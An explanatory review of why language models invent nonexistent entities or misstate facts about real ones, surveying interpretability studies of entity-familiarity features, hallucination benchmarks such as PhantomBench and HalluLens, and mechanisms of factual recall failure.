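# Invented Entities and Misremembered Facts: Two Kinds of Error in Language Models

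## Two questions to ask of any false answer

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes give false answers in fluent and confident prose. Some describe a person, paper, court case or event that does not exist. Others get a fact wrong about something real. Researchers and journalists usually call both "hallucination", but readers have to check them in different ways, and they may have different causes inside the model.

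A language model produces text one piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next and picks one. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that govern this computation. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes three stages of training. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next piece across an enormous body of text, and in doing so acquires grammar and many facts. Developers then train it on instructions paired with suitable responses, and finally adjust it toward responses that human raters prefer.

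A model's parametric knowledge consists of the facts stored in its weights, as opposed to what it reads in the prompt or looks up with a search tool. The weights contain no list of facts that a programmer could read. When asked when a company was founded, the model predicts the next word as it would for any other text, and it can produce a plausible date whether or not training left any trace of the right one. It can also abstain, by declining to answer or saying that it does not know, but only if training has made that response likely enough.

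The meaning of "hallucination" has changed. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. It later came to cover statements that are wrong about the world. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren’s Song in the AI Ocean*, separate these senses by what the output conflicts with: the user's input, the model's own earlier text, or established fact. Only conflict with fact matters here. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe such errors as "overconfident, plausible falsehoods".

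The word "hallucination" is a little misleading. In psychology, as Huang and colleagues note, it means the perception of something absent from reality. That definition fits a model's description of a book that nobody wrote, but it fits a wrong birthday rather badly.

### Existence and storage

Two questions help classify factual errors more finely. The first is whether the entity described exists. An entity is any named person, paper, company, court case or event, and its attributes are facts about it, such as a birthplace, an author list or a date. A model that describes an entity that doesn't exist has produced a fabricated entity. If the entity exists but the model gets an attribute wrong, the model has made a false claim about a real entity.

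The other question is whether the model had stored the right fact. If it had not, the result is an error from ignorance. If the model can produce the right answer under other conditions, such as when the prompt is worded differently, the result is an error despite knowledge. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) focuses on this difference, which most earlier work on detecting hallucinations had ignored.

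The two questions are separate, because models sometimes invent things for reasons other than ignorance and sometimes make false claims about real things for reasons other than faulty recall.

A model can give a false answer about something real because it doesn't know the fact. Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Kalai is a real person, and the three different answers suggest that the model had no date to recall.

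Models also make errors about real things even when they have learned the right answer. Simhi and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, to name the national animal of Greenland. With a plain prompt, it correctly answered the polar bear. It changed its answer to the Arctic fox when they added an instruction to be factual and precise, although nothing in the new prompt was false or misleading.

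The storage question has to be adapted for things that don't exist. The right answer is that there is no such thing, but training text seldom contains a denial of a name that nobody has ever used. A model may still have stored facts that rule the thing out. In *HALoGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models about the "famous meeting" between pairs of historical figures whose lives did not overlap, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. Watt died in 1819 and Nietzsche was born in 1844, so a model that can give both dates has enough information to work out that they never met. Falcon 40B, an open model, accepted the premise for 78% of the pairs, while GPT-4 never did.

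A model may also not confirm that something exists when a user asks directly, but describe it when the question assumes it exists. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) measured this with more than 60,000 invented terms and names. On a sample of the invented entities, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, at its low reasoning setting, treated about 5% as real when asked whether they existed. When asked where they were or where they took place, it gave an answer for about 80%. So for at least three-quarters of these names, the model did not confirm that the entity existed when asked directly, but invented a location for it when the question assumed it did.

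The remaining cases are inventions that nothing in the model prevents. Even when asked directly, Google's Gemma 3 12B classified nearly half of the same invented entities as real. One of the names it described was "Methods in Intelligent Human", which Jung and Gonen had assembled from fragments of conference titles.

| | Right answer stored or within reach | Right answer not stored |
|---|---|---|
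| **The thing exists** | Greenland's national animal: a model answers "polar bear" to one prompt and "Arctic fox" to another | Adam Kalai's birthday: a model gives three wrong dates in three attempts |
| **The thing does not exist** | A meeting between Nietzsche and Watt: a model describes it although it can give dates that rule it out | "Methods in Intelligent Human": a model describes a conference whose name researchers made up |

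The evidence for these placements is uneven. The Greenland case is the only one in which the model was shown to be able to produce the right answer. The birthday and the conference are on the right because nothing suggests the model had stored knowledge of them, which is weaker evidence than showing that it had none.

The number of errors in each cell depends on the model and the facts. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, estimate that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 have stored 95–98% of a set of facts taken from Wikipedia, but fail to recall between a quarter and a third of them without step-by-step reasoning. So for fairly prominent facts like these, most of the models' mistakes are errors despite knowledge. The estimate does not cover private birthdays or obscure conferences.

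### What the output cannot settle

Calling a false statement about a real thing "misremembering" implies that the model had stored the right fact but failed to produce it. A reader can tell from the output that the statement is false, but not whether the model had stored the right fact.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that named Queen Urraca of Castile as the mother of Afonso II, the third king of Portugal. Urraca was his wife, and his mother was Dulce of Barcelona. The model may have stored information about both women and confused them, or it may have stored information about only his wife. Either could produce the same false answer.

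Some classifications name errors by their presumed cause. In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) train models to detect hallucinations and define a "factual recall error" as a wrong fact that arises because the model could not recall or access the relevant knowledge. However, they made their examples by instructing GPT-4o to insert errors into correct text, so no failure of recall produced those errors. The category may still be useful for describing what kind of sentence is wrong, but the data don't support the cause implied by its name.

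Ravichander and colleagues get somewhat closer to causes by searching training text. They sort errors by whether the correct fact was in the training data (Type A), an incorrect fact was there or the model took a fact out of context (Type B), or neither a correct nor an incorrect fact was there (Type C). When models named the wrong colleges for US senators, the text searched commonly contained the right ones. This is useful evidence, but a model may not have stored a fact that appears in its training text. Most developers also keep their training data private, so for several models the researchers had to search public collections instead.

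A reader can often answer the existence question by searching a good library. Answering the storage question requires experiments on the model itself, such as asking it for the same fact in several ways.

### How earlier classifications drew the line

Most published classifications address something like the existence question but not storage. Huang and colleagues divide factual errors into contradictions and fabrications. A contradiction conflicts with something that sources can establish. Their examples are the claims that Thomas Edison invented the telephone, which names the wrong person, and that he invented the light bulb, which gets the relation wrong because he improved on existing designs. A fabrication is a statement that nobody can verify against established knowledge. Their example is the claim that the construction of the Eiffel Tower drove the "Parisian tiger", an animal that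 never existed, to extinction.

Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*, divide hallucinations into six categories, illustrated with examples about the footballer Lionel Messi. Three cover statements that the evidence contradicts. An "entity" error has one wrong element, such as 12 June for Messi's birthday instead of 24 June. A "relation" error has the wrong verb or other connecting word, and a "sentence" error is wrong as a whole. The fourth category, "invented", covers things that do not exist, such as Messi's "famous airplane kick". The last two are "subjective" and "unverifiable" statements. The term "entity" can be confusing because these errors are usually false claims about real entities, while fabricated entities fall under "invented".

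Their annotators applied the scheme to answers from ChatGPT and two Llama 2 models. Entity errors made up 48.3% of the errors found and invented ones 14.1%. These are 2023 models, so the proportions are weak evidence about current ones. The more useful finding is that the annotators had trouble telling the types apart, even with training, a written guide and web evidence. They agreed on whether a sentence contained an error 75.1% of the time, and on the exact type 60.3% of the time.

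### Two hard cases

Some inventions are hard to classify because they are attached to something real. The Nietzsche–Watt meeting is a fabricated entity, because events count as entities and this one never happened, but it is equally a false claim about Nietzsche. Kalai's doctoral dissertation raises the same problem. When Kalai and colleagues asked three models for its title, each gave a different title, year (2002, 2005 and 2007) and university. All the titles and years were wrong. Kalai did write a dissertation, in 2001, so each title could be called a wrong attribute of a real work. But "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", one of the three titles, names a work that does not exist.

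Xu and colleagues partly address this by separating a "fabricated entity" from a "fictional attribution", which is invented information about a real entity, such as a quotation that reliable sources can neither confirm nor refute. That helps with quotations, but an invented event with real participants still fits both descriptions. It is more practical to identify the most specific thing the answer presents as real, ask whether it exists, and record separately which real people or organisations it involves. Under that rule, the meeting and the dissertation titles are fabricated entities attached to real people.

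It also helps to sort individual claims rather than whole answers. Jung and Gonen asked several models for the location of the "Delta Air train crash", an invented event that uses a real airline's name. Gemma 3 12B placed it in North Tarrytown, New York. Mistral 7B reasonably replied that the incident was not widely known, but then described a different incident, also false, at Los Angeles airport in 2017. The researchers inspected 64 answers in which models had abstained and found a false or invented detail elsewhere in 17.2% of them.

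The other difficulty is that failing to find a thing does not prove that it does not exist. One reliable document can establish that a thing exists, but establishing that it does not requires either a fact that rules it out, as with Nietzsche and Watt, or a complete register in which it would have to appear. *HalluLens* (2025), a test that asks models about made-up animals, plants and medicines, among other things, uses the second method, checking its invented names against a fixed reference source.

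Checking a register can also give the wrong answer. Ravichander and colleagues counted a software package in model-written code as hallucinated if it was missing from the Python Package Index, the main public catalogue. They found between 38% and 72% of these packages, depending on the model, in collections of training text. The matches they examined included modules local to one project, packages no longer in use, and packages that the index lists under another name. Many of the "hallucinated" packages may therefore have been real in some setting.

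Jung and Gonen had to address this problem because their test depends on names that refer to nothing. They define a concept as nonexistent if it is unattested, meaning that its name has no exact match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Their program generated 109,573 names, and they discarded the 28.3% that were already in the collection. A web search on a subset of the remaining names flagged 4.6% as existing. Removing those did not change the findings, so the approximation looks good enough for measuring how often models invent things. It is riskier for judging a single name, since a court deciding whether a cited case is real could not accept a roughly one in twenty chance that a case judged nonexistent is real.

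Researchers disagree about what to do with claims that nobody can check. Huang and colleagues put "entirely non-existent" and "cannot be verified" in one category. Zhang and colleagues count all unverifiable content as hallucination to have a clear standard, and acknowledge that others object. Mishra and colleagues call something "invented" only when they can verify that it does not exist. They put a statement such as that Messi enjoys singing for his family, which may well be true, under "unverifiable". Grading instructions in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) likewise distinguish claims that are missing from a reference answer from claims that contradict it. The narrower usage seems better, though less convenient, because a category that includes both the Parisian tiger and Messi's home life cannot be used to measure how often models invent things.

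### Why the sorting might matter

Each cell of the table suggests a different cause and repair. If a model never stored a fact about a real thing, it should look the fact up or abstain, as Simhi and colleagues argue, and a developer might add training data or build a larger model. If the model did store the fact, a different prompt or extra reasoning before the answer may be enough to bring it out. Calderon and colleagues make a similar division and point out that ordinary accuracy scores do not distinguish between the two situations.

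A model has no stored attribute to retrieve for a fabricated entity, and no additional data can supply one, so the only good response is to reject the premise. An editor correcting a finished text can fix Messi's birthday by changing one number but has to remove the airplane kick entirely.

These are hypotheses, and one result counts against the simplest version of them. Jung and Gonen compared how often eight models abstained on invented names, rare real names and common real names. Abstention on invented names correlated strongly with abstention on rare names (0.78, where 1 would be a perfect match) and much less with abstention on common names (0.31). A model has only its training to go on, which may not be enough to distinguish an invented conference from an obscure real one. In that case, asking whether the thing exists would still help a reader decide how to check an answer, but it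 would be a poor guide to what happened inside the model.

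## How a model recognises a name, and why it describes things that do not exist

Models may treat invented names much like rare real ones because they detect how familiar a name is but have no separate way to detect whether the thing it names exists. Researchers have tested parts of this explanation by examining models' internal workings.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A feature is a direction in these hidden states, meaning a particular combination of the numbers. It tends to be active when a particular concept is present, such as basketball or an apology. Researchers usually find features by training a second, simpler network to reproduce the model's internal activity from a large set of components, only a few of which can be active at once. They name each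 feature after the texts that activate it, so the names are interpretations. To find out whether a feature affects behaviour, they strengthen or weaken it while the model runs and see whether the answer changes.

### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They tested it with a name it did not recognise, Michael Batkin. When they entered the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside any conversation, the model added "Pickleball". The answer has no basis, but a sentence like that nearly always continues with a sport. When they asked, as a user would, which sport Batkin plays, the model apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of a sports figure with that name. Developers train models to respond this way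 in the role of an assistant.

The researchers then traced the first word of the apology and found that a group of "can't answer" features pushed the model toward it. These features are active when the assistant questions the premise of a request or says it lacks the information to answer. Features that respond to the format of a conversation activate them directly. Since every user question comes in that format, the model appears to decline by default.

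Batkin's name activated a group of "unfamiliar name" features, which further strengthened the "can't answer" features. A general feature for first names helped to activate the "unfamiliar name" features, so they too may be active by default whenever a name appears. The question also activated sports features that favoured naming a sport, but their effect was weaker.

When the model can answer a question, it has to turn the refusal off. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". Features connected with Jordan had activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, leaving them weak or inactive.

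To test this account, Lindsey and colleagues changed the features directly. When they strengthened the "known" features during the question about Batkin, the model stopped apologising and named a sport apparently at random, such as chess. When they weakened the "known answer" features during the question about Jordan, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". The Batkin experiment shows how an invention can come about. Once the refusal was suppressed, the model produced an answer even without any false information about Batkin.

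### A familiar name without an answer

The same circuit can go wrong without anyone interfering with it. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a co-author of the study, the model declined to name one.

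In the question about Batson, none of the "known answer" features was active. When the researchers strengthened them, the model invented an answer, and more strengthening increased the effect. In the question about Karpathy, several of the features that had responded to Michael Jordan were active, though more weakly, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features. When the researchers substantially weakened these active features, the model eventually declined to answer. It seems to have answered originally because it recognised the name, although it had no paper to give.

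The paper exists, but Karpathy did not write it, so the model made a false claim about a real entity. Once the refusal is off, the model produces the most plausible answer it can, which may be a real title that fits the author's field or an invented one. False familiarity can therefore lead to either kind of error. Lindsey and colleagues assume that the model did not know any paper by Karpathy. If it could name one when prompted differently, the mistake would count as an error despite knowledge.

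Batson is a real person who has written papers, yet the model responded to the name much as it had to Batkin's. The circuit distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones, so it can treat a real person like an invented one.

### Known and unknown entities in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in open models, which other researchers can download and examine. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public database, and tested two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, on facts about them, such as a film's director. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest.

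All these entities came from a database of real things, so the labels show whether the model could answer questions about them, not whether they exist. The labels are also approximate because, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge, a model can guess an attribute correctly, or know an entity but fail on the attributes tested.

For each feature, they then calculated a separation score:

*s*(known) = *f*(known) − *f*(unknown)

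Here *f*(known) is the fraction of known entities on which the feature is active at the last token of the name, and *f*(unknown) is the same fraction for unknown entities. Reversing the subtraction gives the score for detecting unknown entities. A feature active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85 as a detector of known entities, while a feature active on equal fractions of both would score zero.

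The best scores rose from layer to layer until about layer 9 of the smaller model's 26, then levelled off. Some features worked only for one type of entity. To find a general feature, the researchers ranked features by their lowest score across the four types and chose the top one. They also excluded features that were often active on random text. The resulting "unknown entity" feature responded to obscure names and also to altered ones, such as "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine".

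Next they asked the chat version of the smaller model 100 questions about unknown entities. It declined some of them without any intervention. When they added the "unknown entity" direction to its hidden states, at the end of the name and the end of the question, it declined nearly all of them. Adding the "known entity" direction reduced refusals slightly and led the model to make up details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent basketball player it otherwise declined to answer questions about. When they altered the model's weights so that no part of it could write to the "unknown entity" direction, refusals fell sharply.

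Ferrando and colleagues found these features in a version of the model that had only been pre-trained, yet the features also affected refusals in the chat version. They infer that training a model to decline uses a recognition mechanism already built during pre-training.

Recognition also seems to affect recall. When a model recalls a fact, components called attention heads move information about the entity from its name to the place where the answer forms. In Gemma 2, the heads that extract attributes attended more to the names of known entities than to those of unknown ones. Strengthening the "unknown entity" feature reduced this attention, even for known entities. In principle, failing to recognise a name could therefore stop the model from producing a fact it has stored, as well as making it decline to answer.

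The Karpathy example shows that a familiar name is not enough to answer a question, so a model would also need some signal about the particular fact. In an older Gemma model, the researchers found a feature that partly separated questions the model would answer correctly from those it would get wrong. It scored 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The feature was also active on ordinary text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

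### How well the account has held up

Both studies have important limits. Lindsey and colleagues traced features in a simplified copy of the model. They estimate that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the examples they publish are successes. Their interventions had to be strong compared with the features' ordinary activity, and some did not work as expected. For example, activating the "unfamiliar name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. Ferrando and colleagues added directions about twice as large as the hidden states, and saw weaker effects in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

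An intervention this strong can change an answer in a way that never happens in normal use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested for this problem with the same two features in the smaller Gemma 2 model. They confirmed that the features track familiarity, scoring 0.87 for "known entity" and 0.75 for "unknown entity" on the same scale from guessing to perfect. They also confirmed that steering works. The model declined to answer 33% of 400 questions about unknown entities without steering, and 79% with a strong push along the "unknown entity" direction.

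The result changed when Che and Li kept the "unknown entity" feature within the range it reaches on ordinary text. Setting it near the top of that range raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. They then paired questions about known and unknown entities and copied the feature's value from one to the other. If the feature caused the difference in refusals between the two groups, copying it should have reproduced most of that difference, but it reproduced about 12%, again within the margin of error. The method can detect an effect, because a direction associated with refusing instructions did change behaviour when they set it to an ordinary value.

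They also tested the "known entity" feature by giving the same thing two names, such as the video game "Battlefield Play4Free" and its abbreviation "BFP4F". Using the common name instead of the rare one raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Some errors on rare names were therefore errors despite knowledge, since the model could answer when the question used the common name. Copying the whole hidden state from the common name to the rare one recovered almost all the gain, but copying only the "known entity" feature recovered none of it. The hidden state contained information about familiarity, but most of the information that affected accuracy lay outside the labelled feature.

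A broader direction, the average difference between the hidden states for known and unknown entities, gave mixed results. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying it from an unknown entity to a known one reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals, but subtracting it from unknown entities removed only 7%. In Gemma 2, the figures were 27% and 61%. Che and Li suggest that other parts of a model may compensate for what researchers remove. The familiarity signal looks real, but the evidence that one or two features control refusal in ordinary use is now rather weak.

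Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, also separate recognising a name from acting on it. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as what the capital of "Norlandia" is. From layer 5 onward, a simple classifier using the hidden states could perfectly distinguish invented places and things from real ones. Some of the names look invented, which may have made the task easy, but the hidden states also separated obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly. Pushing the model along the direction that best captured the difference between real and fake made it invent more. The direction that favoured the opening words of a refusal was about 83 degrees from one of their detection directions, making the two nearly unrelated, but the researchers caution that this angle does not predict whether steering will work.

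Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, had more success with a newer and larger model, Google's Gemma 4 12B. Steering the model along a familiarity direction at a single layer raised refusals about well-known Polish entities from 24% to 100%, and steering it the opposite way reduced refusals about unknown ones from 73% to zero. However, steering alone cannot show that the model relies on this direction in ordinary use.

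Brzezinka also compared twelve models from four families and found that the hidden states in every family separated real Polish entities from fabricated ones. Only Gemma 4 12B declined to answer without intervention. Alibaba's Qwen3 14B answered questions about obscure Polish entities confidently and was nearly always wrong. So a model can have a usable signal that a name is unfamiliar and still describe the entity, because its training hasn't connected that signal to declining.

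Declining may not be the default in every model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, put 784 questions to the much smaller Qwen3 1.7B. The model declined 147, all about events after its training data ended. Nearly all questions about such events named a year. It declined none of the questions about obscure older facts, although it got about two-thirds of them wrong. For this model, a recent date seems to have prompted refusal more than an unfamiliar name did. Kazei found no distinct feature for invented answers and describes them as ordinary attempts to answer with the fact missing.

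Steering Qwen3 1.7B toward refusal could make its answers begin like refusals, but only about a third continued that way, and the rest went on to answer. Forcing the opening words without changing the hidden states had the same success rate. The steering direction seems to control how a response starts more than what the model can recall.

The default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku is therefore best understood as a result of how Anthropic trained that model. All of these experiments used small or old models, and the leading models of late 2026 may work differently.

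### Asking about invented things

Benchmarks with questions about invented things cannot show which features are responsible, but they cover many more models. Jung and Gonen's PhantomBench contains 62,411 invented concepts: 36,901 technical terms and 25,510 named entities. They made the terms by blending and swapping words in real medical, scientific and legal vocabulary, for example turning "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". They tested 23 models, six of them on the full set, and used another model to judge whether each response was an abstention.

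On average, the six models treated an invented concept as real in 16.2% of responses when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. Across all question types, the rate was 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B, 9.1% for Qwen 2.5 7B, 33.9% for Mistral 7B and 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. These four models are broadly similar in size, so much of the difference probably comes from how their developers trained them.

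Newer and larger models do not reliably do better. Gemini 3.6 Flash treated 6.3% of a sample of invented terms as real when asked whether they existed, but explained 41.6% of them when asked what they meant. It did worse than its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in seven of eight comparisons. When asked where invented entities were or took place, Qwen3 14B supplied a location for 16% and the larger Qwen3 32B for 43%. Specialised training had mixed effects. A medical version of Gemma 3 4B invented answers about medical terms roughly half as often as the general version, but a legal model built on Mistral 7B invented answers 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the original.

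Name recognition alone does not easily explain the gap between asking whether something exists and asking what it means, since the name is the same in both questions. The form of the question must also matter, because asking for a meaning assumes that there is one. Even a direct question does not always help. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 whether it was sure it knew an entity, it leaned toward "yes" for unknown entities too.

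The name also has some effect. Jung and Gonen found that models invented answers slightly more often when a name was closer to a real concept or looked more like ordinary language. The correlations, about 0.2, fit the idea that familiar parts can make a new name seem familiar, but they leave most of the variation unexplained.

A low rate of invention can also be misleading, because a model that declined every question would be useless but would still get a perfect score on invented concepts. Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen3 8B declined most often on invented concepts, but they also tended to decline more often when Jung and Gonen asked about common real ones.

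*HalluLens* makes this trade-off easier to see, because it tests the same 13 models, all from 2024, on both invented things and answerable questions. Its invented species and medicines recombine parts of real names. For businesses, events and products, the researchers had two language models propose names and a third combine them, because models often recognise their own inventions as fictional. The researchers checked the names with a web search. The answerable questions come from Wikipedia pages, which the researchers assume were in the models' training data.

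| Model | Accepted invented things as real | Declined answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6.9% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2% | 83.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 29.6% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 39.8% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 4.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 86.4% | 7.8% |

Llama 3.1 405B accepted the fewest invented things, but it declined more than half of the answerable questions. GPT-4o did the reverse. Differences in caution don't fully explain these results, because Qwen 2.5 14B did better than Claude 3 Haiku on both measures. Some refusals of answerable questions may have been reasonable because the model had not stored the fact.

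GPT-4o accepted 66% of the recombined species and medicine names but only 19% of the invented businesses, events and products. "Penapis lusitanica" has the form of a real scientific name, and few readers could tell that it is not one. Models may also have learned to respond differently to different subjects. The Gemma models declined to describe invented medicines, but they declined to describe real ones too, so those refusals are not evidence that they recognised the inventions.

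### Whether absence from a corpus is good enough

Jung and Gonen searched for exact matches in a document collection called Dolma. This search can miss real things that appear under a slightly different name, or that are too recent for Dolma, which ends in 2023. To estimate how often the first problem occurs, they generated variants of 2,260 invented names and found that 6.9% had at least one variant in the collection. This figure is probably too high, since about a third of the matches they inspected named something different. Removing all the affected names hardly changed the results.

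Some models also replaced an invented name with a similar real one without telling the user. Asked about "deathinducing excitation", for instance, a model might describe the "death-inducing signaling complex", a real complex in cell biology. The benchmark counts this as a hallucination even if the description is accurate. Treating every switch to a very similar name found in Dolma as an abstention would have lowered the average hallucination rate by only 0.45 percentage points.

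Technical terms are harder to judge, because a phrase can have a meaning even if nobody has written it before. One of the benchmark's invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a model that explains the phrase as skin inflammation caused by the drug has interpreted it sensibly, without necessarily inventing anything. The benchmark accepts such a guess if the model makes clear that it is guessing, but counts a confident explanation as a hallucination. A conference or an election, by contrast, either took place or did not. Absence from a large corpus is therefore better evidence of non-existence for named entities than for terms, and the hallucination rates for terms may be somewhat too high.

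A weakness of the named entities is that some of the invented names may read more like general descriptions than proper names. Two people rated samples of the names from 1 to 5 for how specific they sounded, and the invented entities averaged 2.6 while rare real ones averaged 3.6.

The method is stronger for studying recognition, where the question is whether a name appeared in the model's training data. OLMo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on the same version of Dolma that Jung and Gonen searched, so a name missing from Dolma did not appear in that stage of its training. Jung and Gonen compared the ways the model declined to answer, such as expressing uncertainty, asking for context or suggesting a typing error. On a scale where 0 means an identical mix of responses and 1 means no overlap, its responses to invented names differed from those to rare real names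 by 0.05, and from those to common names by 0.30. Other models were trained on different text, which may have included some of the "non-existent" names.

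## How recall of a stored fact goes wrong

When a model recognises a name, it attempts an answer, but it still has to find the right fact among everything it associates with that name. Recall can fail at several points, and the result is often a real place, person or date that answers a different question.

### From a name to an answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traces how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Here Beats Music is the subject, ownership is the relation and Apple is the attribute. For each model, the study used about 1,200 sentences that the model completed correctly.

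Each layer has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. In the early layers, the MLPs add information about the subject at the last token of its name. The researchers saw this using the logit lens, a method that converts a hidden state from partway through the model into a ranking of words, as if it came from the final layer. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off the early MLPs cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

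Next, information about the relation moves to the last token of the sentence, where the answer will form. Attention heads in the upper layers then use the relation to extract the matching attribute from the subject and carry it to that token. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered the probability by 35–45%, and this effect occurred at earlier layers.

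Extraction involves selecting the right attribute from many others. In GPT-2's hidden state for the subject, that attribute ranked about 1,000th on average, and the attention heads raised it to first place in at least one layer for 68% of the sentences. The account therefore fits most, but not all, of GPT-2's correct answers.

Any of these steps could fail. The early layers may add too little about the subject, the relation may have too little influence, or the heads may extract the wrong attribute. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes attention heads that extract the same attributes from a subject whatever the question. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these heads still promotes "basketball". Other heads attend mainly to the relation and promote many possible answers to it. They don't support "basketball", because it is not a country, but a wrong answer of the right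 type with a strong link to the subject could gain support from both kinds of head. This suggests why some errors are so plausible.

### Early and late failures

Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers, but Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) applied similar methods to wrong ones in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*. They asked three models to complete tens of thousands of sentences with facts such as headquarters, native languages and capital cities. For each wrong answer, they used the logit lens on the MLP outputs at the end of the subject's name. If the right answer did not reach the top 1% of the vocabulary at any layer, they called the error an enrichment failure, meaning that the early layers had not retrieved enough about the subject. Otherwise, they called it an extraction failure, meaning that the later attention heads had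 failed to select the right answer.

| Model | Correct answers | Errors from early (enrichment) failure | Errors from late (extraction) failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.7% | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 24.8% | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 26.6% | 67.3% | 32.7% |

Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J has more early failures because it lacks general knowledge. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the results for Pythia, which answered slightly fewer questions correctly than GPT-J but failed mostly at the late stage.

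In an early failure, Llama 2 gave Japan as the origin of mantecadas, a Spanish pastry. In a late one, it gave Chicago as the origin of Darrell Nulisch, a singer from Dallas. The researchers also estimated how strongly each subject was associated with the right and wrong answers by comparing the numbers that represent the words at the model's input. In late failures, the average score was 1.69 for the wrong answer and 1.17 for the right one. In early failures, both averages were lower, at 0.81 for the wrong answer and 0.47 for the right one.

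To test which components caused the errors, the researchers added random noise to the subject's name and kept the cases in which the noise made the model prefer the right answer. They then restored the original output of one component at a time to see which ones brought the error back. The early MLPs mattered most for early failures, and the upper attention layers for late ones.

The division is approximate. For Llama 2, the top 1% of the vocabulary is 320 tokens, so a right answer could qualify through a loose association. Some of the "errors" may also come from ambiguous wording. Llama 2 completed the test sentence "Korrespodent is formed in" with "April". The researchers marked this wrong because they wanted "Ukraine", but a date would fit the sentence just as well.

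Yu and colleagues then trained the models to strengthen the right answer at both stages. On reworded versions of questions that Llama 2 had missed, this raised accuracy to 47.6%, compared with 41.8% after ordinary training on the same answers. The gain is modest, and the method requires someone to supply the right answers.

A late failure does not prove that the model could have given the right answer. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to isolating errors made despite knowledge, because it selects facts that Llama 2 7B Chat gave correctly with one wording and incorrectly with another. For example, the model completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics. When asked for Barrow's professional field, it replied that this was "not clear from the provided biographical information".

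Researchers tracked the right answer's rank at each layer, at the last token of the prompt. At the layer where it did best, it ranked first in 31% of the cases that ended in a wrong answer, compared with 78% of those that ended in a right one. In most of the wrong-answer cases, the fact never surfaced, although the model had stored it. In some others it surfaced, but later layers suppressed it. Failing to find the answer inside the model during one question is therefore weak evidence that the model has not stored it.

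### Wrong answers that resemble recall

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, divide wrong answers into associated and unassociated hallucinations, based on how much the answer depends on the subject. A model that says Barack Obama was born in Chicago makes an associated error. He was born in Honolulu but has a strong association with Chicago, so the model may be using something it has learned about him. The error is unassociated if the model says that the little-known Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, since it may simply be naming a likely city.

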